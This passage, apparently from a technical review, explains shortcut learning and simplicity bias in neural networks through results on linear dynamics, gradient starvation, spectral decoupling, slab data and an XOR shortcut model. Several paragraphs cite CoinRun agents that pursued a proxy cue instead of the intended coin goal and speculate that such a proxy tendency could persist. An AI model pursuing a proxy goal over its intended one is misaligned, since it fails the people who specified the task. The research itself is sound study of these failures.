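Puli and colleagues used the difference between the losses to design variants of the logistic loss that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise, which pushes all margins towards the same value. These variants reduced shortcut learning in neural networks on several vision and language tasks, without labels for the spurious feature. Puli and colleagues proved their uniqueness theorem only for linear models with more examples than input dimensions, so it does not by itself explain why the variants worked in neural networks. But the experiments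 suggest that the preference for large margins contributes to shortcut learning in these networks.

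## Competition between features during training

A network can rely on a shortcut because it learned the spurious feature before the core feature, or because learning the spurious feature kept it from learning the core feature at all. Discussions of simplicity bias often conflate these effects, but they need different remedies. Longer training removes the shortcut in the first case but not in the second.

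### Order in a two-layer linear network

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the order of learning for a linear network with one hidden layer. The network's output is y = W₂W₁x, and gradient descent lowers the squared loss in very small steps. The network can represent only linear functions, but its output depends on products of weights, so it learns those functions differently from a model without a hidden layer.

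Saxe and colleagues assume *whitened* inputs, which are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance. The correlations between inputs and outputs then contain everything there is to learn. A standard operation from linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits them into *modes*. Each mode connects a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. Let a be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and b the weight from there to the output pattern. The network has learned the mode when ab = s. During training,

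da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each weight multiplies the other's rate of change. When both are close to zero, both change slowly, even though the error is still large. The point a = b = 0 is a *saddle*, where the gradient vanishes but a small push in the right direction grows. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

which has the solution

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀).

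Here u₀ is the starting value. The curve is S-shaped, with a long plateau, a steep rise and a levelling off at s. It reaches half its final height at

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s).

For u₀ = 0.001, this half-time is about 3.5 time units for a mode of strength 1 and 11.0 for a mode of strength 0.25. At t = 7, the strong mode is within 0.1 per cent of its final value, while the weak mode has reached 12 per cent of its own.

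The hidden layer causes this order. Without it, the weight for each mode would follow dw/dt = s − w, and every mode would reach half its final value at t = 0.7, whatever its strength. Smaller starting weights spread the modes further apart in time. If u₀ is one millionth, the half-times are 6.9 and 24.9.

The exact solution requires special starting weights that keep the modes from interacting. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that the solution was also a good approximation for small random weights. It roughly matched a network with tanh units on the same task, though they warn that this match probably depends on the problem.

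Both modes eventually reach full strength, so learning order alone produces a lasting shortcut only if training stops early. However, a network with N hidden units can represent at most N modes, and the only stable outcome keeps the N strongest. If there are more than N modes, the weaker ones are permanently missing because of limited capacity, not because of how training proceeded.

### Order in other architectures

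*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) describes the same staged learning in several other kinds of network. The paper calls a function simple if the architecture can express it with few units. A unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that the network applies across an image) or an attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in the input). A simple function has few modes in a linear network and few kinks in a ReLU network.

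Their argument starts from the fact that a narrow network's solution can be reproduced in a wider one. Splitting a hidden unit into two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero. In the wider network, this point is usually a saddle, because the additional unit could reduce the loss further. Two units with equal weights also receive equal gradients, so they stay equal, and a wide network can train for part of the time as if it were narrow.

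A network moves from one saddle to the next in order of complexity only if one direction or unit grows well before the others. In two-layer linear networks, the data determine which direction grows first. If the starting weights have a small size ε and the two strongest directions in the data have strengths s₁ > s₂, the weights along the weaker direction are still only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when those along the stronger one reach order 1. In quadratic networks and simplified attention layers, the unit that happens to start with larger weights grows first.

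Zhang and colleagues prove the results about narrow solutions and equal units for a broad class of architectures. They support their claim that training moves from saddle to saddle with heuristic arguments and simulations, and note that a different initialisation can make the stages disappear. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) prove in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that the fastest way out of the saddle at zero has weight matrices close to rank one in the later layers, so these layers pass on essentially a single pattern. Their proof covers only the start of training, but they conjecture that the network then visits further saddles of increasing complexity.

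A function that needs few units can still be hard to learn. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, give the example of sparse parity, in which each of D inputs is +1 or −1 and the right answer is the product of k of them. A network needs only about k units to compute this once the relevant inputs are identified. But no single input correlates with the answer, so the gradient initially contains very little information about which inputs to use. Singh and colleagues prove that, at a fixed level of noise in the gradient, the variety of functions in the initial hidden layer must grow roughly like D^(k−1) for learning to begin. The number of units a feature needs therefore does not in general predict which feature a network will learn first.

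### Two features that predict the same label

Without modification, the model by Saxe and colleagues cannot represent a shortcut. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the core feature equals the label, no other input can correlate with the label, so there is no spurious feature. A network with a single output also has only one mode.

A small change to the model makes the competition visible. Take the two-feature data again, with a core feature equal to the label and a spurious feature of size k whose correlation with the label is c = 1 − 2q. Give each feature its own hidden unit, which makes the network a *diagonal* linear network. Let w be the weight on the core feature, as a product of two layers, and v the spurious contribution to the output. With squared loss and equal starting weights in the two layers,

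dw/dt = 2w(1 − w − cv) and dv/dt = 2kv(c − cw − v).

These equations have the same form as a standard model of two species competing for food. Each feature grows in proportion to its current size and to the error it can still reduce, and growth in either feature leaves less error for the other to reduce.

For k = 2, c = 0.9 and starting weights of 0.001, the spurious contribution rises first and peaks at about 0.85. By then it has removed most of the error, so the core weight grows at about a fifth of its original rate. The core weight reaches one half at about t = 12, compared with t = 3.5 without the spurious feature. It then continues towards 1 while the spurious contribution falls back to zero.

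The length of the delay depends on q, the share of training cases in which the features conflict. Once the network has fitted the spurious feature, the core weight's growth rate is 1 − c² = 4q(1 − q) times its original value. This factor is 0.19 when 5 per cent of cases conflict and 0.08 when 2 per cent do. With no conflicting cases, it is zero and the core weight stops growing. In the example with k = 2, the core weight then stays at about 0.02 and the spurious contribution at about 0.98. Even under squared loss, the network can therefore rely permanently on the spurious feature because it learned that feature first, provided the feature fits every training case.

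This resembles CoinRun, where agents ignored the coin when every training level placed it at the end wall, but behaved considerably differently when 2 per cent of levels placed it elsewhere. Training agents for longer on the same mixture of levels would test whether having few conflicting levels only delays learning the intended goal. If it does, the agents should run past the coin less often as training continues. If the tendency persists, the proxy is suppressing the intended goal in a way that the squared-loss model does not capture.

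### Gradient starvation under logistic loss

The logistic loss doesn't require the network to match an exact target output, so one feature can make the remaining gradient very small without fitting every case perfectly. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for the resulting slowdown in learning other features. They study a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two features that occur only in one class, so each identifies the class perfectly when present. The common feature is present in every example of this class, and the rarer one in a fraction ρ of them.

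The result is easiest to express in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the right class's probability to the wrong class's. When training stops, the network's log-odds on an example with only the rarer feature are at most ρ times its log-odds on an example with only the common feature. If ρ is 0.1 and training stops when the network gives the right class a probability of 99.99 per cent on the common-feature example, a log-odds of 9.2, then its log-odds on the rarer-feature example are at most 0.92, a probability of 72 per cent.

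Strictly speaking, this is a delay, because the limit rises as training continues. But the limit would permit 99 per cent confidence in the rarer feature only once the error probability on the common one had fallen to about 10⁻²⁰. No real training run would reach that level, because the log-odds grow more slowly than the logarithm of training time. In practice, therefore, learning a feature later can be almost the same as having it suppressed.

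Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, then trained a standard network to tell them apart. The network classified all the modified test pictures correctly but only 43.2 per cent of unmodified ones. It relied on brightness and had not learned a usable rule based on the animals' appearance. The experiment does not show whether it would have learned one eventually.

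#### Feature strengths and responses

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) give a definition based on the end of training rather than its speed. They use a *fixed-kernel* approximation. In a very wide network with standard starting weights, each weight moves so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the changes in the weights. One can then calculate how each weight affects the output on each example at the start of training and use these numbers as fixed inputs to a linear model. The *neural tangent kernel* measures the similarity between examples based on these inputs.

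Pezeshki and colleagues arrange these numbers in a matrix with one row per training example, multiply each row by the example's label, and apply the singular value decomposition. This gives a set of features, each with three properties:

- Its strength s_j is the size of the feature in the training data as a whole.
- Its weight u_ij in example i describes how much of the feature that example contains, and with which sign.
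- The response z_j is the sum of the margins of all examples, each multiplied by u_ij. It measures how much the trained network uses the feature.

In the model by Saxe and colleagues, a feature's strength was its correlation with the output. Here strength does not depend on the labels, because multiplying a row by +1 or −1 leaves the strengths unchanged. It measures how strongly the initial network responds to the feature, which is closer to availability. The weights u_ij show how predictive the feature is. If they are all positive, the feature correlates perfectly with the label.

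By definition, feature i starves feature j if making feature i stronger lowers the network's response to feature j at the end of training. In symbols, dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0, where s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j* is the network's final response to feature j.

The training loss is the logistic loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the weights θ. Let α_i = 1/(1 + e^(m_i)) be the slope of the loss for an example with margin m_i. At the optimum,

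z_j* = (s_j²/λ) · Σ_i u_ij α_i.

The response to a feature thus depends on the feature's strength and on how steep the loss still is on the examples that contain it. If another feature has already given these examples large margins, their α_i are small and the sum shrinks.

The theorem covers two features and assumes that each belongs almost entirely to its own example or block of examples, with a small overlap δ between them. If the first feature is stronger than the second, the response to the second falls as the first is strengthened. The proof also uses an approximation for small α_i and keeps only the leading terms in δ.

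Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the effect with two training examples and a larger overlap. The first feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 in the examples. The second has weights of −0.6 and 0.8, and its strength is fixed at 2. For λ = 1, raising the first feature's strength from 2 to 6 increases the response to it from 1.46 to 3.62 and reduces the response to the second by about a quarter, from 0.21 to 0.16.

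#### Why the loss matters

With squared loss, the same fixed features do not starve each other. If the target is a margin of 1 for every example, the optimum is

z_j* = s_j²/(s_j² + λ) · Σ_i u_ij.

This formula does not depend on any other feature's strength, and without a penalty it does not depend on the feature's own strength either. For fixed features, the algebra therefore rules out gradient starvation under squared loss. Pezeshki and colleagues only conjecture that the absence of gradient starvation explains why some classifiers trained with squared loss are more robust.

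This does not contradict the two-feature example, in which the core weight stopped growing under squared loss when there were no conflicting cases, because the theorem counts features differently. When the core and spurious inputs always agree, the decomposition merges them into a single feature, and the definition of starvation does not apply to its parts. The theorem therefore does not cover the original CoinRun situation, where the coin is always at the end of the level during training. With some conflicting cases there are two features, but each mixes the core and spurious inputs. The theorem's assumption of nearly separate examples also fits poorly, since a typical spurious feature occurs in almost all of them.

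### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues propose to replace the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the outputs, (λ/2)·Σ_i f(x_i)². They call this *spectral decoupling*. Since the square of an output equals the square of its margin, the loss for each example becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)m².

With the penalty, every example has the same best margin, about 3.4 for λ = 0.01, regardless of the other examples or the strengths of the features. The penalty discourages the network from becoming more confident through a feature it has already learned, so the remaining way to lower the loss is to learn other features of the examples with small margins.

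The penalty has a similar effect to the loss functions by Puli and colleagues, which also push all margins towards one value. As with squared loss, equal margins rule out the shortcut only when there are more examples than weights. Without conflicting cases, all margins in the two-feature model are equal from the start, so the penalty does not favour the core feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues first tested spectral decoupling on two crescent-shaped groups of points. When a straight line could barely separate the groups, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units trained without it used only the horizontal coordinate and placed its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight penalties, dropout (switching off random units during training) and a different optimiser did not change this. Spectral decoupling produced a curved boundary farther from both groups. The table gives their results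 on images.

| Test | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original pictures | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially altered pictures | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarially altered pictures | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits, correlation reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

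The coloured-digit task is a weaker test of gradient starvation than it appears from the numbers. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that recognised every digit by its shape would score only 75 per cent. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training cases. It was therefore the more predictive feature in training, and a network could come to rely on it without any gradient starvation.

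On test pictures modified to contain only the reversed colour and no digit, both networks scored 9.4 per cent, so both had learned to use colour. The ordinary network was almost completely confident in its wrong answers, while the one trained with spectral decoupling was much less so. When the digits were visible as well, the ordinary network scored 23.9 per cent and the one trained with spectral decoupling scored 67.2 per cent. Spectral decoupling had evidently not removed the shortcut, but it had left the network able to use shape when shape and colour disagreed.

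The way the settings were chosen also makes the results look better than a user could expect. For the coloured digits, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned their method and the competing methods on the test data, which they caution is not generally possible. For CelebA, they used a variant with four adjustable numbers, chosen to give the highest accuracy in the worst group. This tuning requires labels for the spurious feature, although training does not. Sagawa and colleagues equalised the groups by discarding photographs, which works about as well on CelebA but requires group labels for the whole training set.

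### What the fixed-kernel approximation leaves out

The fixed kernel turns the network into a linear model, which makes the theorem possible but excludes any change in the features. In the networks studied by Saxe and colleagues, a pathway that has already grown learns faster, and this positive feedback, which a fixed kernel lacks, creates the order of learning. On the two-feature data with k = 2 and no conflicting cases, a linear model with fixed features splits the output between the spurious and core features in a ratio of 4 to 1. The ratio is about 44 to 1 in the diagonal network, where both layers change and the weights start at 0.001.

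The theorem does not describe the course of training either. Pezeshki and colleagues make the problem tractable by replacing gradient descent on the weights with a process that adjusts one number per training example. Both processes reach the same solution but may take different paths to it. The theorem therefore shows that a stronger feature can permanently reduce the use of a weaker one. It does not show that the weaker feature's gradient vanishes during training, which is what the name "gradient starvation" suggests.

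All of their experiments used ordinary networks whose features were free to change. The improvements are evidence that the penalty helps in such networks, but they do not confirm the fixed-kernel explanation, because any method that evens out the margins might have the same effect. The theorem also predicts only that a weaker feature will be used less, whereas *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* found experimentally that fully trained ReLU networks can ignore complex features completely. Explaining this requires a model in which the hidden units can change direction during training.

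## Shallow non-linear networks: why the simple feature is learned first

In a linear network of any depth, the output can only rise or fall at a constant rate as an input increases. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when an input is very high or very low and "no" when it lies in between. This input determines the answer but has no correlation with it, so a linear network gives it no weight. We can therefore use linear models to compare strong features with weak ones, or reliable features with unreliable ones, but not simple features with complex ones.

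A ReLU network with one hidden layer can use both linear and complex features, because two kinks are enough to separate a middle band from the values on either side. Its hidden units change direction during training, but theorists can still work out what gradient descent does for some carefully chosen data. In these cases, gradient descent pulls a unit with random starting weights strongly towards a linear feature and hardly at all towards a complex one.

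### Counting linear pieces

Harshay Shah and colleagues built artificial data for this comparison in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their simplest feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates them. In a *k-slab* feature, the two classes alternate across k separate bands. A classifier that uses only this feature needs k − 1 linear pieces to classify every example correctly, so a 5-slab feature requires four and a 7-slab feature requires six.

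A typical dataset had one linear feature and 49 slabs. Each feature predicted the label perfectly by itself, so there were no conflicting cases in training (q = 0). The researchers rotated the data at random so that no feature coincided with a single network input.

To find out which features a trained network used, they scrambled a feature by giving each example that feature's value from another example chosen at random. This keeps the feature's usual range of values but removes its connection with the label. They then measured how well the network's outputs still ranked positive examples above negative ones, using the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

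Scrambling the linear feature reduced the AUC to 0.5. Scrambling all the slabs at once left the AUC at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's confidence in its answers. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units on data with one linear feature and 249 complex ones. Networks trained without the linear feature used the slabs and reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

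The researchers repeated the test with pictures that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it was trained on the vehicle pictures without the digits.

In another experiment, the simple feature was less reliable than the complex ones. For 10 per cent of the examples, its value was in an uninformative middle range, so a classifier using only this feature could be right at most 95 per cent of the time. The 7-slab features still predicted the label perfectly. The networks nevertheless used only the noisy linear feature and scored between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent on new data, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay.

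The same networks scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent on the training data, which is more than the linear feature alone allows. Like the over-parameterised linear classifiers, they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a slab that would have classified them correctly.

### Why the pull towards a slab cancels

Harshay Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem for a smaller version of these data. The first input equals the label y. The second is a 3-slab, which is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1, equally often, for positive ones. The other d − 2 inputs are random noise. The network has h hidden units with fixed output weights of ±1/√h, and gradient descent trains only the first layer, starting from small random weights. The loss is the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − m), which falls linearly as the margin m increases, reaches zero at m = 1 and stays there.

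Consider one hidden unit with output weight v, and call its weights on the linear input and the slab w₁ and w₂. An example affects these weights only if the unit is active on it, meaning that its weighted sum is positive. The effect is proportional to the label times the input:

- For the linear input, this product is always +1. Every active example therefore pulls w₁ in the same direction.
- For the slab, the product is +1 on positive examples in the upper band, −1 on positive examples in the lower band and 0 on negative examples. If the unit is active equally often on the two outer bands, their pulls on w₂ cancel.

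The total pull on w₂ is

(v/4) · [Φ((w₁ + w₂)/s) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/s)],

where s is the size of the unit's weights on the noise inputs and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is zero when w₂ is zero. With 100 inputs, w₂ typically starts at about a tenth of s, which gives a pull of about 0.02v. The pull on w₁ is about 0.5v, or 25 times as strong.

Learning the linear feature then further reduces the gradient on the slab feature's weight. As w₁ grows, it alone determines whether the unit is active, so the unit becomes active on all positive examples or on none. In both cases, the two Φ terms become equal.

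According to the theorem, after a few steps w₁ is about 2/√h in size, while w₂ has hardly moved from its starting value and is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. By then almost all margins are close to 1, where the hinge loss becomes flat and learning stops. The network therefore does not learn the slab, although it has enough units to use it. The proof requires large d and at least on the order of d² examples.

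### Wider classes of data

The slab theorem covers one specific dataset. Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for any data in which the features are independent given the label and exactly one feature is linearly separable. They define simplicity bias as dependence on a *low-rank projection* of the input, where a few directions in the input space determine the network's output even though the remaining directions contain enough information for another network to classify the data accurately.

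The theorem concerns an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained with the logistic loss. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the trained network depends only on the linear feature, no matter how many complex features could also separate the classes. The proof relies on an earlier result that such a network converges to a max-margin solution.

This seems to contradict Harshay Shah and colleagues, who describe simplicity bias as a loss of margin because a boundary that used all the features would lie farther from the data. But they measure margin as a distance in the input space, while the other paper measures it as the network's output relative to the size of its weights. A complex feature needs more weight to produce the same output.

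However, the theorem does not show whether the linear feature is learned first because it is simple or because it is large. Its assumptions put the two classes at least 2 apart along the linear feature and at most 1 apart along any complex one, so the linear feature also has the advantage that large features have in linear models. The distances in the slab theorem are also 2 and 1, but Harshay Shah and colleagues state that their result still holds when the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the slab does.

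Morwani and colleagues also looked for low-rank dependence in real images. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on 2,048 features from a pretrained image network. For Waterbirds, the small network relied almost entirely on three directions in the feature space. When they replaced everything outside these directions with values from another picture, accuracy fell only from 91.9 to 91.5 per cent. The experiment does not show whether the three directions encoded the bird or the background.

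#### Data that no straight line can separate

In both theorems, a linear rule is sufficient to classify the data. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop this requirement. They start training from very small weights. The outputs are then close to zero and the slope of the logistic loss is nearly the same for every example, so the hidden units hardly influence one another. The growth of each unit depends only on its direction v, through the function

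G(v) = ½ · average of y · ReLU(v·x).

G is large and positive if the unit tends to be active on positive examples, and large and negative if it tends to be active on negative ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that some units turn towards the directions where the absolute value of G is greatest, while the others stay so small that they barely affect the output. The number of these directions depends on the data, not the network's width, so a very wide network initially behaves like one with only a few units.

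Tsoy and Konstantinov then consider data with an XOR-like pattern, where the positive examples cluster around two opposite points and the negative ones around two others. G has four such directions for this data, one for each cluster. If a network with four units converges to these directions, a wide network does too, and it keeps no other features. They do not prove that the four-unit network converges this way, but they support it with experiments. When they trained 4,096 units on such data, almost all ended up in four directions.

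They also tested whether long training makes a network lose complex features. They trained an image network on pictures of a handwritten digit above a photograph, where the digit always matched the photograph's class. At several points in training, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's last-layer features to predict the photograph's class when the digit no longer matched it. Accuracy peaked at about 45 per cent, compared with around 90 per cent for a network trained on photographs alone. When the classifier was slightly regularised, accuracy then fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. This suggests that longer training can make a shortcut worse when the simple and complex features never conflict in the training data.

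### An XOR label with a linear shortcut

None of these theorems includes conflicting cases, so we cannot use them to predict how many conflicting cases a network needs to learn the core feature. The most detailed treatment of this question is LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026). They follow a ReLU network from random starting weights to its accuracy on conflicting cases.

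Each example has d inputs, all of them +1 or −1:

- The core feature is the XOR of the first two inputs. The label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither of them correlates with the label by itself.
- The spurious feature is the third input. It equals the label except in a fraction q of the examples.
- The other d − 3 inputs are noise.

Here "simple" means low-degree. The spurious feature is linear in the inputs, while XOR is quadratic because it depends on the product of two inputs.

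The network averages the outputs of its hidden units. Each unit computes a · ReLU(w·x), and training changes both the output weight a and the first-layer weights w. Training minimises the logistic loss by stochastic gradient descent, with a fresh batch of examples at every step. Memorising exceptions therefore does not help, which rules out the explanation that applies to over-parameterised linear classifiers.

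Four hidden units are enough to compute XOR. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that this kind of network learns XOR from only slightly more than d examples if there is no spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar asked whether the same amount of data is still enough when there is one.

#### The first steps (phase Ia)

LaBonte and Muthukumar split each unit's weights into a spurious weight on the third input, a core part in the direction that helps with XOR, an opposing part in the direction that hurts, and a noise part. At the start, the spurious weight grows at the rate

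a(½ − q).

The core part grows at the rate

(√2/4) · |a| · P,

where P is the probability that the core part decides whether the unit is active. This factor arises from the same cancellation as with the slab. If both of the first two inputs change sign, the XOR label stays the same. The original example and its mirror image then pull the core part in opposite directions. If the unit is active on both, the pulls cancel.

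In a random unit, the core part is only about 1/√d of the total weight, so it rarely determines whether the unit is active. For d = 100, P is about 0.11, and at q = 0.1 the core part grows about ten times more slowly than the spurious weight. For d = 10,000, it grows about a hundred times more slowly.

In about half of the units, the spurious weight initially has the wrong sign for the unit's output weight. These weights start out tiny, and the pull reverses their signs within about √(log d)/(η√d) steps, where η is the learning rate. By the end of phase Ia, every unit contributes to the shortcut.

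Tsoy and Konstantinov's function G does not account for random initialisation. On these data, a unit that responds only to the spurious feature has a G of (1 − 2q)/4, while the best direction for XOR has a G of √(2 + (1 − 4q)²)/8. The XOR direction has the higher G when q is above one eighth, but LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, for large d, the network learns the spurious feature faster at first for any fixed q below one half. A feature is easy to learn in this model if random units already respond to it a little, even if a more useful direction exists.

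#### Exponential growth (phase Ib)

Once the signs match, the spurious weight and the output weight speed up each other's growth, as the two layers of a linear network do, and both grow exponentially. After about log(log d)/η further steps, the spurious weight is larger than all the other parts of the unit combined.

The core part also grows exponentially in this phase, but it starts much smaller, and nothing suppresses it yet. By the end of the phase, the sign of the network's output equals the third input on almost every example, so the network gets nearly all agreeing cases right and nearly all conflicting ones wrong.

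#### Suppression (phase II)

Phase II makes up most of the training. The margins now have almost the same size on all examples, about +γ on agreeing cases and −γ on conflicting ones, where γ is the average squared spurious weight. The spurious weight grows at a rate proportional to

1 − q − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)).

As γ increases, this rate approaches zero, so growth slows. The rate does not turn negative as long as q is smaller than about e^(−γ).

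The growth of the core part now falls exponentially with γ. On agreeing cases, this happens for the same reason as in gradient starvation, which is that the margins are large and so the loss is almost flat. Conflicting cases need a different explanation, because the network is badly wrong on them and the slope of the loss is close to its maximum, so they might be expected to teach it XOR.

The conflicting cases produce a large loss but almost no information about the core feature, because each example has a mirror image and their gradients on the core part nearly cancel. The spurious weight now determines which units are active, so the same units respond to both examples. The slope of the logistic loss is also almost identical for the two, because it hardly changes once a margin is very negative. These gradients are large but point in opposite directions, and their sum shrinks exponentially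 with γ.

### The theorem and its assumptions

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with high probability, the trained network's accuracy approaches 100 per cent on agreeing cases and 0 per cent on conflicting ones as d grows. This holds after at least roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature. The main assumptions are:

- The conflict share q is much smaller than 1/log d, so it has to approach zero as the number of inputs grows.
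- The starting weights and the learning rate are small.
- The number of hidden units is larger than log⁵ d but at most polynomial in d.
- The batches are large, with many more than d examples each.

The theorem describes the network at a particular time in training. It shows that the usual amount of data is not enough for the network to learn XOR, but not that the network would never learn it. In this respect it is weaker than the slab theorem, where the hinge loss ends training. But it does show that a shortcut can delay learning of the core feature even in a network that would learn that feature easily if the shortcut were absent.

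LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof also requires inputs of +1 or −1, only one core feature and one spurious feature, and training with plain stochastic gradient descent. Other optimisers, such as Adam, may behave differently.

### When conflicting cases are more common

The assumption about q matters only in phase II. If q is a fixed number, the spurious weight cannot keep growing, because the conflicting cases eventually pull it down as hard as the agreeing cases pull it up. This happens at the margin

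g = ln((1 − q)/q).

At this point, the slope of the loss is q on each agreeing case and 1 − q on each conflicting one. Agreeing cases make up a fraction 1 − q of the data and conflicting ones a fraction q, so their contributions to the gradient cancel and γ stops increasing. The suppression of the core part therefore stops getting stronger.

To estimate what happens next, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduce the network to a single representative unit with one spurious and one core weight. The XOR rule is right on both kinds of cases, so both increase the core weight. Their combined effect is q(1 − q) + q(1 − q) = 2q(1 − q), and the squared output weight multiplies this by g. The core weight therefore grows exponentially at the rate 2q(1 − q)g. If the spurious weight starts at its equilibrium value √g and the core weight at a small value w₀, the core weight catches up after the time

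ln(√g/w₀) / (2q(1 − q)g).

The table gives the results for w₀ = 0.01. One unit of time is 1/η training steps, or 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.05.

| Conflict share q | Equilibrium margin g | Growth rate of the core weight | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 |

When q = 0.1, √g is 1.48, so the core weight has to grow by a factor of 148. The logarithm of 148 is 5.0, and dividing it by 0.396 gives a crossing time of 12.6. The starting value w₀ matters less than q. Making w₀ ten times smaller raises the crossing time at q = 0.1 only from about 13 to 18.

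In all three rows, the spurious weight takes about 11 to 13 time units to go from 0.01 to its equilibrium. Rare conflicts therefore hardly change how fast the network learns the shortcut, but they make it rely on the shortcut for much longer. As q approaches zero, the crossing time goes to infinity.

Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.001 makes conflicting cases a hundred times rarer but increases the crossing time only about 32-fold, so the network trains on about a third as many conflicting cases before the crossing. In this model, the core feature is delayed mainly because enough conflicting cases take time to accumulate.

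In the one-unit model, raising q from 2 to 4 per cent shortens the crossing time from 35 to 21 units. If longer training eventually leads CoinRun agents to go for the coin, one could check whether the same increase in q shortens their delay by a similar ratio, though the model's absolute times have no meaning for CoinRun.

#### How far the one-unit calculation can be trusted

The calculation is not a theorem about the whole network. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved only an upper limit on how fast the core part grows in phase II. In the reduction, they treat this limit as the actual growth rate and adjust it so that the conflicting cases keep contributing. They also ignore how the growing core weight affects the margins, which is a good approximation until shortly before the crossing.

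For the full network with a constant q, the evidence consists of simulations. The main ones use 100 inputs, usually 10 hidden units and batches of 5,000 examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar repeated them with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units. When q was large enough, the spurious weights rose and then fell, and several units began to learn XOR around step 500. The network eventually classified both agreeing and conflicting cases correctly.

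In a run with q = 0.1, by contrast, the spurious weights kept rising in phase II and the core weights remained small. The one-unit model has no threshold in q below which this happens, since it predicts a crossing for every q above zero. The core feature might have emerged later in that run, but showing whether it always does would require a full analysis.

### The shortcut survives

The simulations also differ from the one-unit model in how the network learns XOR. In the model, a single unit's core weight overtakes its spurious weight. In the simulated networks, units specialise, some with large core weights and small spurious ones, and others with the reverse. More units specialise in XOR as q increases, but some units for the spurious feature remain even when q is high.

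In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already found the same division in experiments with other features. In one of their datasets, the label was the product of ten inputs, each +1 or −1, and the spurious feature was the product of four others. They also found that easier spurious features slowed the learning of the core feature more. LaBonte and Muthukumar derived this slowdown mathematically for their own data, but they observed the separate groups of units and the survival of the shortcut only in simulations.

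A network that answers conflicting cases correctly may therefore still contain the shortcut. If the same is true of agents, an agent that has learned to go for the coin could retain a tendency to run to the right, which might reappear when the units for the coin respond weakly. None of these simulations involves an agent, so this is only a possibility.

The separation can also help Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a finished network. This method assumes that the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations support this assumption when q is large enough, and retraining can then strengthen the units for XOR and weaken the others. But when conflicting cases are as rare as their theorem requires, the core weights are still close to their random starting values at the end of training, so a new last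 layer has almost no learned core feature to use.

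## Conditions on the data, the network and the optimiser

The XOR model combines a linear spurious feature, very few conflicting cases and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A proof about this combination does not show how much each condition contributes. Other studies change one condition at a time, mostly in small networks and on artificial data. Their results largely agree about the data but conflict about the optimiser, partly because the studies define "simple" differently.

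### Predictivity and availability

In most datasets, features differ both in how easy they are to extract and in how well they predict the label, so it is hard to tell which property leads a network to rely on one feature over another. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues generated data in which they could set the two properties separately. Each example has a core value and a shortcut value. Both follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +μ for one class and −μ for the other, and μ can differ between the features. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, which is 0.9 for μ = 1.28. Its availability depends on a factor α, which multiplies the feature's value before that value is placed along its own random direction in the 100-dimensional input. The ratio of the two features' α values plays the same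 role as the size k in the two-feature regression.

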